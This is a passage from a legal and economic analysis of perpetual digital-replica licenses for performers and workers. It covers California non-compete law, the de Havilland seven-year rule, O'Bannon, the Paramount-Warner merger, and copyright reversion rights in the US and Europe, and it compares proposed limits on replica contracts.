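A replica clause could pass this test and still lower a worker's pay as much as a non-compete would, as it did in the bidding example with two studios. The test is whether she can work for someone else, not how much demand there is for her work. Suppose a company licenses a voice actor's replica forever and stops booking her. Her income falls, but she can still accept any other job. A court that called this a non-compete would have trouble explaining why buying a synthetic voice isn't one too, when she would lose the same bookings either way.

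### Three clauses in California

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from engaging in "a lawful profession, trade, or business," with a few exceptions, such as for people who sell a company. The rest of the contract can survive.

The state's Supreme Court applied this strictly in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). An accounting firm had barred a tax manager, Raymond Edwards, from working for certain clients for 18 months after he left. The firm argued that he could still be an accountant for everyone else, but the court held that even a partial restraint was void. Since 2024, that reading has been an explicit part of the statute for employment contracts.

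In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the same court applied a more lenient rule to contracts between businesses, holding that a restraint in such a contract is void only if it harms competition unreasonably. A replica clause in an actor's film contract would probably fall under the strict rule. If an actor makes a replica at home and her own company licenses it to a studio, the lenient rule seems more likely to apply.

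Suppose an actor has finished a film in California, and her employment contract contains one of these perpetual clauses.

| Perpetual clause | Likely result under section 16600 | Settled law or inference? |
|---|---|---|
| The studio may use her replica, and so may anyone else she licenses | Enforceable | Inference, but a fairly safe one |
| Only the studio may use her replica | Probably enforceable, unless she can't get live work without the replica | Inference, and the least certain |
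| Only the studio may use her replica, and she may not do similar live work for anyone else | She can do the live work, but the studio probably keeps its license | Settled that an employer can't ban later work, inference that the license survives |

The first clause doesn't restrain her from doing anything. She could challenge the second by arguing that licensing her replica is itself a lawful business, and that under *Edwards* a studio can't bar her from even part of her trade. A court might hesitate to accept this, because exclusive licenses are an ordinary way to sell creative work. For example, a novelist who gives one publisher exclusive rights to a book can't sell the same book to another, and that isn't usually considered a non-compete.

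She would have a better argument if other studios needed the replica to hire her. In one version of the bidding example, studio A charged its rivals $600 to use it, which left her earning what she would under a non-compete. A California appeals court refused to enforce a comparable charge in *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), where a consulting company demanded a fee from a client that had hired one of its employees. The employee had not agreed to the fee, but the court refused to enforce it because it would have made changing jobs harder for people like him.

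Studio A would reply that its fee is for using the replica, not for hiring the actor. That distinction is reasonable when a production can do without the replica, but it would be less convincing if game companies had stopped hiring actors whose voices they couldn't also clone.

California lets an employer restrict outside work while a job lasts. A studio might therefore defend the third clause by arguing that a perpetual license makes the relationship perpetual, so the ban on live work never restricts a former employee. This argument would probably fail, because it would let any employer avoid section 16600 by adding a license for the employee's photograph to every contract.

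Even if the actor wins, she gets back only her freedom to do live work. The studio keeps exclusive rights to her replica, so she is in the same position as someone who signed the second clause.

In most other states, courts enforce a non-compete if they consider its length and scope reasonable, so a permanent ban on acting would be hard to defend. Some courts would shorten the ban instead of voiding it. A studio could avoid the problem by limiting the ban on live work to a year and making only the replica license perpetual.

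### The seven-year rule

California also bars anyone from enforcing a personal services contract against an employee more than seven years after the service began, under section 2855 of its Labor Code.

The best-known case on the rule involves Olivia de Havilland, who signed with Warner Bros. in 1936. The studio had options to keep her for up to seven years. If she refused a role, it could suspend her without pay and add the lost time to the end of the contract. She refused several, and when the seven years were up in 1943, Warner claimed she still owed it about six more months of work.

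Warner argued that the law allowed seven years of actual work, so an actor who kept refusing bad parts would keep postponing the end of her contract. In *De Havilland v. Warner Bros.* (1944), a California appeals court held that the limit was seven calendar years and that de Havilland couldn't waive it in advance. It reasoned that people who become more skilled should have a chance to move up and seek the best pay they can get. De Havilland then moved to Paramount, where she won an Academy Award for *To Each His Own*.

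That reasoning fits a perpetual replica clause well. A performer who sold the rights to her replica for $500 at 20 can't seek a better price for them at 30, however good she has become. In the original dispute, if Warner had owned a replica of de Havilland, it could have suspended her without pay and cast the replica in the part she refused.

The rule itself fits much less well, because it concerns work that the employee still owes, and a studio that uses an actor's replica in year 12 isn't asking her to do any. De Havilland's victory didn't stop Warner from showing *The Adventures of Robin Hood*, and a studio would argue that a replica is another asset it paid for while the actor worked there. The actor could answer that a replica, unlike an old film, can be used to create new performances. That's a good reason to change the law, but a judge may not think it's enough to extend the existing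 rule to replicas.

Some replica contracts require more from the worker. If an actor had promised to come in for a new scan every five years, she could probably refuse after the seventh year. The answer is less clear for an exclusive license. If she licensed her replica to a rival in year 12 and the studio sued, the studio would be trying to enforce her promise of exclusivity. She could argue that the promise was part of her services contract and expired with it, while the studio would say that it had bought a property right. No case seems to settle this.

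In 1987, California legislators adjusted section 2855's seven-year limit for the music industry, allowing record companies to seek damages from singers who leave after seven years still owing albums. They didn't include a time limit in the state's 2024 law on replica contracts, so a court may be reluctant to find one in section 2855.

### O'Bannon and the price of zero

In 2009 Ed O'Bannon, a former UCLA basketball star, brought an antitrust suit against the NCAA after he saw himself in a video game. The player on the screen had his build and jersey number but not his name, and nobody had paid him. A game character recognizable as a real athlete is a digital replica, since it plays games that he never played. The case is therefore about as close as antitrust law has come to such replicas.

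The NCAA's member colleges had agreed on rules that barred them from paying athletes for the use of their names, images and likenesses. O'Bannon argued that this was price-fixing by buyers, with the price fixed at zero.

College athletes also signed forms that let the NCAA use their names and pictures for promotion. The players alleged that the NCAA treated these forms as a permanent release of their rights that let it keep using their likenesses after they left college. Mundy-Jackson's account of the NCAA's position relies on the players' complaint, and the two sides disputed what the forms allowed. The courts decided the case on the rule against payment, not on the releases.

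They used a test called the rule of reason, which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff must show that the restraint seriously harms competition in a particular market.
2. If so, the defendant can show that the restraint has benefits for competition.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive rule would achieve much the same benefits.

In 2014 Judge Claudia Wilken found that top college programs competed for recruits who had no comparable place to go. Without the rule, some colleges would have offered athletes a share of the licensing money to attract them. The NCAA replied that amateurism made college sports popular, and Wilken partly accepted this. But she thought college sports could stay popular if colleges covered athletes' full cost of attendance and put up to $5,000 a year in trust for each athlete.

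An appeals court agreed in 2015 that the rule broke antitrust law and upheld the first remedy. But it struck down the $5,000 payments by two votes to one, because the majority considered cash unrelated to education incompatible with amateurism. O'Bannon had proved that the buyers illegally restrained competition, but the athletes still couldn't get cash from colleges for their likenesses.

The NCAA began letting college athletes sell their likenesses to outside companies in July 2021, after several states passed laws requiring it. A 2025 settlement allowed colleges to pay athletes directly. In 2024 the game company EA offered thousands of college football players $600 each and a copy of the game to appear in it.

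Unlike most of the evidence on replicas and pay, this case shows a real price, which rose from nothing to $600 after buyers stopped acting together. But the license covered a game rather than every future use, and EA offered stars and substitutes the same amount. With thousands of players to choose from, EA had little reason to bargain with any one of them.

### Why one studio's clause is harder to attack

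O'Bannon could challenge an agreement that covered every important buyer. A contract between one studio and one actor is also an agreement, but it leaves other studios free to offer her better terms. The actor would have to show that the clause harms competition in the whole market, and lower pay for one person doesn't prove that.

American law also forbids a single company to monopolize a market, whether as a buyer or a seller. But courts usually look for a share well above half, and no studio hires anywhere near half of all actors. An actor might argue that the relevant market is the one for her own replica, which the studio controls entirely. Courts rarely accept a market that narrow, since almost anyone with an exclusive contract would then be a monopolist.

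If every studio demanded perpetual rights, the practice would probably be legal as long as each had decided to do so independently, even though actors would have nowhere else to go. If the studios had agreed to demand them, the case would be much more like *O'Bannon*.

The major studios negotiate together through AMPTP, but antitrust law generally exempts collective bargaining with a union. The exemption is broad enough that in *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), the Supreme Court let football teams jointly impose a wage of $1,000 a week on some players after talks with their union had failed. So union actors can't easily use antitrust law against terms that AMPTP proposes in bargaining. Companies that buy replicas from nonunion workers don't have this protection. If several avatar companies agreed never to pay royalties, the people behind the avatars would have a good case, though nobody seems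 to have alleged such an agreement.

Exclusive licenses could raise antitrust claims if one company collected enough of them. Imagine a market with 1,000 voice actors whom game companies regard as interchangeable. A platform with exclusive rights to 20 of their replicas would control 2% of the supply, which wouldn't worry a court. With 400 it would control 40%, and a new platform might struggle to find enough voices. Courts usually start to take such claims seriously when the share reaches about 30% to 40%.

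The length of the licenses would matter in that case, although most replica laws don't address it. A rival can soon bid for voices held under one-year exclusive contracts, but if the contracts last forever, it can only wait for new actors. But such a lawsuit would need expert economists, and an actor who had earned $750 from her replica couldn't pay for them.

### Defining the market and counting the buyers

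A court needs to know which other jobs a worker could take before it can say how much power a buyer has. Lawyers and economists often start by imagining that one company does all the hiring in a proposed market and cuts pay by about 5%. The market is broad enough if the cut is profitable, but if too many workers leave for it to be profitable, the market should include the jobs they left for.

Suppose a company employs 1,000 film writers, who each earn $200,000 and produce work worth $240,000. A 5% pay cut saves the company $10,000 on each writer who stays and costs it $40,000 in lost profit on each one who leaves. If 100 leave, it saves $9 million and loses $4 million, so film writing is a market of its own. If 300 leave, it saves $7 million and loses $12 million, so the market must be defined more broadly.

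Screen actors would have to pass the same test. A well-known film actor could probably pass it easily, since few other jobs pay as well. Extras would find it harder if many of them could earn about the same in shops or restaurants, even though they have less bargaining power in other respects.

Hollywood writers made this kind of case in 2026, when Paramount was trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery. The Writers Guild of America's *Complaint* (2026) proposed three markets: writing for films with budgets of $100 million or more, writing for television series, and "overall deals," which are multi-year contracts that pay established television writers to work for only one studio. The union alleged that the merged company would hire 35% of the writers in the first market, 36% in the second and 38% in the third.

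The choice of market mattered because federal guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it gives a company more than 30% of a market and adds at least moderately to concentration. The states that sued over the same merger put the companies' combined share of all wide-release film distribution at about 27%, according to the Washington State Attorney General. For expected blockbusters alone, they put it above 30%, as Axios' *States file lawsuit to block Paramount Skydance-Warner Bros. Discovery merger* (2026) reports. The union alleged shares above 30% in all three of its markets for writers.

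The guidelines measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the companies' market shares. In television, Warner employed 16% of the writers and Paramount 20%. The squares of those shares add up to 656, while the square of their combined 36% share is 1,296. The merger would therefore raise the index by about 640 points, to nearly 2,600. The guidelines presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and takes the total above 1,800. The Trump administration has kept these guidelines, which date from 2023, according to Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025).

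The numbers only create a presumption, which the companies can rebut. Truth on the Market's *Paramount’s Mission* (2026), a critique of the case against the merger, points out that Warner's share of the box office rose from about 12% to 18% in one year because of a few successful films. A writer's choice of employers may not have changed in that time. The same article treats the labor argument as more serious.

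There is a precedent for using antitrust law to protect writers' pay. In 2022 a federal court blocked Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because the merger would probably have reduced advances for authors of expected bestsellers. Film has also lost buyers, according to the screenwriter David Koepp. He told the writers' union that he took his script for *Panic Room* to 19 plausible buyers in 2001 and that there are now only a handful.

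The U.S. Department of Justice closed its investigation in June 2026 after concluding that the merger was unlikely to reduce output. It reasoned that because demand for creative workers depends on output, the labor concerns gave it no grounds to act.

This is a reasonable argument if studios can lower pay only by hiring fewer people, as in the standard monopsony model. It is weaker when buyers bid for a particular person. In the bidding example, the performer worked one day however many studios wanted her, but her pay fell from $1,000 to $400 when she lost a bidder. A merger could cut pay in the same way without canceling any films.

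Twelve states and the writers' union sued separately in July over the Paramount-Warner merger. The states' case focused on theaters, cable companies and audiences, so only the union's focused on workers' pay. Both settled on September 21, before any court had tested the alleged market shares at trial. *States settle lawsuit over Paramount-Warner merger* (Grantham-Philips and Sisak, 2026) reports that the union still thought the merger would hurt writers but said continuing alone would have cost millions of dollars.

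Under the states' settlement, the company must release 30 films a year for two years, then 32 a year for the next three. It owes union health and retirement funds $30 million for each film it falls short. It must also spend an extra $1.5 billion on American film production over five years. These promises should protect some jobs, but the reported terms don't require the company's two studios to bid against each other for talent, and they don't mention digital replicas.

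*Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the merger closed on October 6, 2026, and that the combined company is now called Skydance. It owns both Warner Bros., which de Havilland sued to leave, and Paramount, which hired her afterwards. Nobody appears to have published comparable market shares for actors, but the two studios were major employers of actors too. For an actor whose replica a third studio already holds, the merger may have turned two independent bidders into one.

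## Which limits would protect workers' pay?

A short, fixed limit on how long a replica license can last would probably best protect the pay of a worker who bargains alone, provided she can't waive it. Union members can do better with per-project consent and a minimum fee for each use, but those protections only work if someone has the means to refuse a buyer and check its accounts. This ranking rests on the bidding model and on an analogy with copyright, because nobody has measured how any limit affects replica pay.

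Four other limits are worth comparing with these three: a ban on exclusive rights to the replica, a ban on transfer, mandatory representation by a lawyer or union, and disclosure before hiring.

### A day's pay under each limit

In the earlier bidding example, a studio would earn $1,000 from a day of the performer's live work, or $650 from her replica after running costs. She could earn $400 by teaching instead. When studio A sublicensed the replica to B and C for $100 per use, the performer's pay fell from $1,000 to $450.

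A ban on transferring the replica would reverse the whole loss. B and C could no longer earn $550 without her ($700 − $50 − $100), so each would again bid $1,000, and she would earn $1,000. But the ban works only because it leaves two studios without the replica. If C left the market, she would earn $400 with or without the ban.

Now suppose that A may sublicense the replica, but the performer gets $300 each time anyone uses it. A's profit from the replica falls from $650 to $350, so A bids up to $650 for her live work. B's and C's profits fall from $550 to $250, so each bids up to $750, and one of them hires her at that price. The other two studios use the replica and pay her $300 each. She earns $750 + $300 + $300 = $1,350, more than she made before anyone copied her.

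A $500 fee would bring her total to $1,950. At $700, no studio would use the replica, and her total would return to $1,000. These totals are generous because they assume that three studios want her on the same day and wouldn't accept anyone else.

The table applies the same method to two other versions of the example. In the last column, every production needs both her live work and her replica, and A has exclusive rights to the replica.

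| Limit | Two studios, A holds the replica | Three studios, A sublicenses for $100 | Three studios, A has exclusive rights and charges $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | $450 | $400 |
| License has expired | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Per-project consent, given only to a studio that hires her | $1,000 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Ban on exclusive rights to the replica | $400 | $450 | $1,000 |
| Ban on transfer | $400 | $1,000 | $400 |
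| $300 per use | $950 | $1,350 | $700 |

Only the license's expiry restores her full pay in every column, though she has to wait for it. In the last column, B and C can't get the replica at any price, so a ban on transfer doesn't help her. The table omits representation and disclosure because they affect what she charges for signing, not what the clause does afterward.

### How buyers could get around the limits

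| Limit | Harm it removes | Harm it leaves | Way around it | How a worker would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | Competition from the replica in later years | Everything before expiry | Automatic renewal, or renewal as the price of the next job | A new performance after the end date |
| Per-project consent | Uses she would refuse | Pressure to agree | Hiring only people who consent, or calling a whole franchise one project | Her replica in a production she never approved |
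| Ban on exclusivity of the replica | Rivals having to pay the holder | Lower bids from the holder | A bonus she must repay if she licenses to a rival | She can read it in her own contract |
| Ban on transfer | Cheap replicas for rivals | Lower bids from the holder | Selling finished scenes, or the whole company | An unfamiliar company using her replica |
| Payment per use | Free substitution | Any loss above the fee | A token fee, or counting 500 videos as one use | Payment records, if she can see them |
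| Compulsory representation | Signing terms nobody explained | Terms that every buyer demands | A lawyer whom the buyer picks and pays | She would know when she signed |
| Disclosure before hiring | Surprises after she has turned down other work | Terms she can't afford to refuse | A line deep in a long packet of forms | The date on the papers |

Some of these workarounds would undo a limit completely. Under a transfer ban, A could make the scenes itself and sell B the footage for $150, which would cover its $50 running cost and leave the same $100 profit. B would earn $550 without hiring the performer, so it would bid $450 again. A useful ban therefore has to stop the holder from making replica performances for other companies.

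Selling the whole company is harder to deal with, because few legislators would let one actor block a merger. Germany's copyright act, in the translation published by its Federal Ministry of Justice, offers a compromise. A company normally needs a performer's consent to transfer rights in a performance, but not when it sells its business. The performer can then revoke the rights if she can't reasonably be expected to accept the new owner, and she can't waive that power in advance. But a contract can waive the consent requirement, and neither protection covers the rights a producer needs to make and exploit a film.

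Breaches of a time limit or a payment rule would be the hardest to detect. An avatar video posted in year four of a three-year license might be a new performance or an old clip, and only the company would know which. The U.S. Senate bill on replicas would require platforms to remove an unauthorized replica after receiving a proper notice, but someone would have to find the replica first. Requiring companies to date each performance and report it to the worker would make most of the other limits easier to enforce.

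Disclosure alone would probably do little if every buyer wanted the same clause, since few workers who learned early about a non-compete negotiated over it.

### Copyright's 35-year limit

American copyright law has tried for two centuries to give creators a second chance to sell their work. For much of that time, copyright came in two terms, and the second was supposed to benefit the author. Mark Twain sold the first term of *The Innocents Abroad* cheaply but kept the renewal rights, and the book became his best-selling book.

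Most authors did less well. *US Termination Rights* (Yuvaraj and Giblin, 2025) describes how publishers' standard contracts took both copyright terms at once and paid nothing extra for the second. In 1917 George Graff Jr., who co-wrote "When Irish Eyes Are Smiling," needed money and sold a music publisher his renewal rights in that song and 69 others for $1,600, or about $23 a song. The renewal right was meant to protect authors with little bargaining power, but the Supreme Court held in 1943 that they could sell it in advance.

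Congress replaced renewal with a stronger right in 1976. Creators can now end a transfer of copyright after about 35 years, "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary." They have to notify the owner two to ten years ahead and file the notice with the Copyright Office.

Few have done so. Yuvaraj and Giblin report that the works named in termination notices make up at most 1.6% of the copyrights registered in the corresponding years, 1978 to 1985. The people who file notices are also unusually successful. Of the 840 literary works covered by notices, 305 were by Francine Pascal, who created the *Sweet Valley High* series.

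That count probably understates the right's effect, because an owner who expects a termination notice may offer better terms first. In 1983 the son of Winnie-the-Pooh's creator, A. A. Milne, agreed not to use his termination rights in return for a new contract. By one estimate, the contract earned the family trust hundreds of millions of dollars more. Such evidence is anecdotal, though, and Pooh is not a typical property.

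The 35-year wait is one reason for the low use. At an interest rate of 5%, the rate used in the earlier estimate for Connor Yeates, only 18% of the value of a perpetual replica license comes after year 35. At 20%, the share is about 0.2%. A three-year limit would leave the worker 86% of the value to sell again at the 5% rate, or 58% at the 20% rate.

People also lose claims by getting the procedure wrong. Daniel DeCarlo, who created Sabrina the Teenage Witch, lost his claim because he counted 35 years from publication instead of from his contracts. A replica license should therefore end automatically, so that a former extra doesn't have to send a notice decades later.

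Even a termination right that nobody can waive may have gaps. An employer counts as the author of what its employees create, so the employees have no copyright transfer to terminate. A written agreement can have the same effect for a commissioned contribution to a film. Record companies routinely put similar wording in album contracts, although it is doubtful that the exception covers albums.

Companies may also be able to use foreign law to avoid limits on replica licenses. When members of Duran Duran tried to reclaim their American copyrights, an English court ruled in 2016 that their notices breached a contract governed by English law. In 2019, an American appeals court rejected a similar claim against the composer Ennio Morricone. Avatar companies often hire performers in other countries, so a limit on replica licenses should apply regardless of which country's law the contract names.

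None of this lets an actor reclaim her replica today, because copyright protects works, not faces or voices. It is evidence, by analogy, of how buyers respond to a limit on long-term grants of rights.

### Germany's ten-year limit on exclusivity

Germany has a shorter limit aimed at buy-outs. If an author grants exclusive rights for a flat fee, the exclusivity ends after ten years. The buyer may keep using the work, but the author can license it to others too. The parties can agree to extend the exclusivity only after five years, when both know more about what the work is worth. Otherwise, only a collective agreement can take away the author's right to license the work to others. Austria has a similar rule with a 15-year limit, as JUSLINE's *Recht zur anderweitigen Verwertung nach fünfzehn Jahren bei pauschaler Vergütung* shows.

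A similar rule for replicas would help a performer when studio A's rivals, B and C, must pay A for access to her replica. After ten years she could license it to B and C herself, and her pay in the last column of the first table would rise from $400 to $1,000. The rule wouldn't help her in the first column, because A could keep using the replica instead of hiring her.

However, the existing rule wouldn't protect her. German law extends some authors' rights to performers, but not this one, and a separate section excludes film. Authors can also give up the limit from the start for minor contributions. If the same exception applied to replicas, it would probably cover an extra's face in a crowd.

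Under German law, a performer is entitled to separate, fair payment if a company starts using her performance in a way that the contract allowed but that nobody knew about when it was signed. She can't waive this right in advance, and if another company acquires the rights and starts the new use, that company owes her the payment. An actor who signed a broad release in 1995 could argue that making a replica from the footage is a new type of use. A studio might answer that the replica's performances are new and don't use the old one. No court appears to have settled the question.

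### Rights that performers seldom use

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive gives authors and performers a right to fair pay, regular reports on how buyers use their work, and more money if the original fee turns out to be disproportionately low. They can also revoke exclusive rights that a buyer isn't using. The directive prevents contracts from overriding the rights to reports and extra pay, but doesn't extend that protection to the right of revocation.

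Yuvaraj and Giblin (2025) found in *Statutory Reversion Rights in Europe* that five countries ban all waivers of the revocation right and 14 allow them only in some circumstances, usually through a collective agreement. The other eight don't mention waivers, so buyers there can probably exclude the right in their contracts.

Suppose a company pays a performer €1,000 for unlimited use of her recordings and earns €200,000 from them. If the directive covered a replica made from those recordings, she could ask for a larger share, and the company's reports would help her prove the amount. Revocation would be much less useful, because most countries allow it only when the buyer isn't using the rights at all, and a company can keep an avatar in an online catalog for almost nothing.

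European performers also have an older right to take back sound recordings after 50 years, if the producer has stopped making them available. The producer gets a year's notice and can defeat the claim by putting the recording back on sale. German performers can't waive this right. But two evaluations found that nobody seemed to have used it by 2018, though it had existed for only a few years by then.

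Britain's version of the right has another flaw. When a performer uses it, the copyright in the recording expires instead of returning to her. The UK Intellectual Property Office warned in a study that one member of a group could therefore end the other members' continuing royalties. British policymakers have also explored broader reversion rights, but as of 2024 performers could still permanently sign over their economic rights to producers, according to *Performers' rights in the age of generative AI* (Bouvard, Cooper and Thomas, 2024).

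Fear of losing work discourages people from using the stronger rights. An evaluation of Dutch copyright law found that most authors didn't dare claim fair pay because they expected to lose contracts or be blacklisted. A 2016 study for the European Commission reached a similar conclusion about ten countries. Its economic model suggested that reversion rights could strengthen authors' bargaining power, but the need to go to court removed much of the benefit.

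The European Parliament's draft of the 2019 directive let creators revoke their rights if a company failed to send the required reports, but negotiators removed that provision. Such a rule would suit digital replicas, because a company that risked losing its license would have a reason to keep good records.

Spain limits publishing contracts to 15 years, but some publishers there have also gotten around the limit by adding clauses that renew contracts automatically. To prevent this, a limit on replica licenses would need to require a new signature for each renewal, ideally near the end of the old term. Even then, a studio could make renewal a condition of the worker's next job.

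### What would the limits cost?

Publishers made the main economic objection in the 1960s, when American officials proposed returning copyrights to authors after 20 or 25 years. They said they needed longer to recover their investments and that the change would make copyrights worth less, and a music industry representative predicted a "death knell."

Buyers would presumably pay less for a shorter replica license, but a lower fee doesn't necessarily leave the worker worse off. In the two-studio market, the clause costs her $600 and is worth $650 to A for each day of work. If she works one such day a year and the replica stays useful for ten years, the clause costs her $6,000, ignoring interest. She might sell it for $6,250 if she bargains well. At the same yearly price, a three-year license would bring her only $1,875 at first, but she would keep $4,200 in later wages that the ten-year license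 would have taken, or she could sell another license.

Without a limit, she loses $5,500 over the ten years if she needs the job and signs for $500. With a limit, she can lose at most $1,800 over the first three years, even if the studio pays her nothing for the license. The limit saves weak bargainers thousands of dollars at little cost to good ones.

Irwin Karp, who represented American authors in the 1960s, replied to the publishers that under the law at the time they already lost their rights if an author died before the copyright's 28th year, and that they had shown no evidence that this hurt them. That is a fair argument for a limit of 25 or 30 years, but it doesn't show that a company could recover the cost of an expensive replica in three years. However, the scans and recordings behind most known replicas took little time or money.

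Expiring licenses can also make old productions harder to extend. Suppose a studio wants to add scenes to a 2027 film in 2040, using 40 replicas whose licenses have expired. If the studio had a 95% chance of finding and signing each performer or heir, its chance of getting all 40 would be only 13%. Anyone who knew the rest had signed could also hold out for a very high price.

Letting buyers keep using finished works, as the Senate bill would, avoids most of this problem. The studio could show the 2027 film forever. It would need permission only for the new scenes, where it could replace anyone who refused. An exemption for minor roles, like Germany's, would make clearance even easier, but it would remove the protection from extras, who have the least bargaining power. Exempting finished works therefore seems better.

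People who are happy to license their replicas could lose work too, particularly under per-project consent. An advertiser that would pay $20 for a video won't wait while a platform asks the actor about each script. Consent by type of product would cause much less delay and would still let someone rule out diet pills. Requiring performers to have a lawyer could be worse for cheap deals, because the legal bill might use up the whole fee. A time limit causes less trouble, since a satisfied performer can renew.

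The most serious drawback of these limits may be that studios switch to synthetic performers. Suppose every studio can use a synthetic performer that earns it $550 after running costs, compared with $650 from a real performer's replica. A studio that holds the replica will pay the real performer at most $100 per use before it switches, so a $300 minimum would earn her nothing. No studio would bid more than $450 for her live work either, whatever her contract said.

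No direct evidence yet shows whether restricting replicas leads buyers to use more synthetics. The risk that they will switch is probably small for stars and large for extras and anonymous avatars, whose faces matter little to the buyer. It is also larger with a high minimum fee than with a time limit, which needn't make a replica more expensive to use while the license lasts. A union can respond by restricting synthetics as well, as SAG-AFTRA has begun to do, but a performer bargaining alone can't.

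Experience with copyright doesn't show how large these costs would be. Yuvaraj and Giblin found only five studies that tried to measure the effects of European reversion rights. Almost nobody uses those rights, so they can't cost buyers much, and the studies contain little evidence of either benefit or harm.

### Who can use these limits without a union?

A time limit on replica rights, and bans on transferring them or making them exclusive, can protect a worker who signs whatever the buyer gives her. She doesn't have to understand the clause, refuse it or know what her replica will be worth. But the law has to make these limits impossible to waive, and someone other than the worker, such as a state labor agency, should be able to enforce them, because suing a buyer can end a career.

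The limits work better together. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate* criticized the 2024 version of the Senate bill because even a license capped at ten years could be broad enough to take away people's control of their own voice and likeness. A worker with no union would be safer with a nonexclusive license of about three years that the buyer can't transfer.

Per-project consent protects a worker less when the buyer can hire someone more agreeable, though it still has some value if she can't give it in advance. Payment per use is the hardest limit to secure on its own. When American officials suggested in the 1960s that publishers could avoid rights reverting to authors by paying continuing royalties, authors objected that a token royalty would be enough to defeat the rule. A replica buyer could do the same by paying one cent per video unless someone set a minimum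 fee.

Unions can set limits through collective agreements, and performers seem to notice the difference. Nunu, Mosoreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Study on contractual practices affecting the transfer of copyright and related rights*, surveyed and interviewed European authors and performers. Film and television performers reported more bargaining power because of collective agreements, while authors in the same industry had little and often signed buy-outs. Still, 84% of respondents in the industry said their pay was rarely or never fair. The respondents chose to take part, and these findings reflect their opinions rather than measurements of pay.

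Germany gives freelancers a partial substitute for collective bargaining. Associations of authors or performers can negotiate standards for fair pay with companies in their industry, and an arbitration board can propose terms if talks fail. But any party can reject the proposal within six weeks. American freelancers who agreed on a minimum price would risk an antitrust claim, because the exemption for collective bargaining mainly covers employees.

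Employees outside entertainment may need a different time limit. A teacher or customer service worker could reasonably let an employer use her replica while she works there, so the license could end when the job does. The employer would then have less to gain from dismissing her and keeping the copy. Some European countries have applied a weaker version of this idea to copyright. Lithuania, for instance, returned rights in most works to the employees who made them after five years, unless their contracts said otherwise, and employers could easily add such a term.

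An employer could try to avoid such a rule by offering severance pay in exchange for a new license, as the company in the anonymous post reportedly did. A law could require the employer to pay the severance whether or not the worker signs, and to make any offer for the replica separately, a few months after she leaves.
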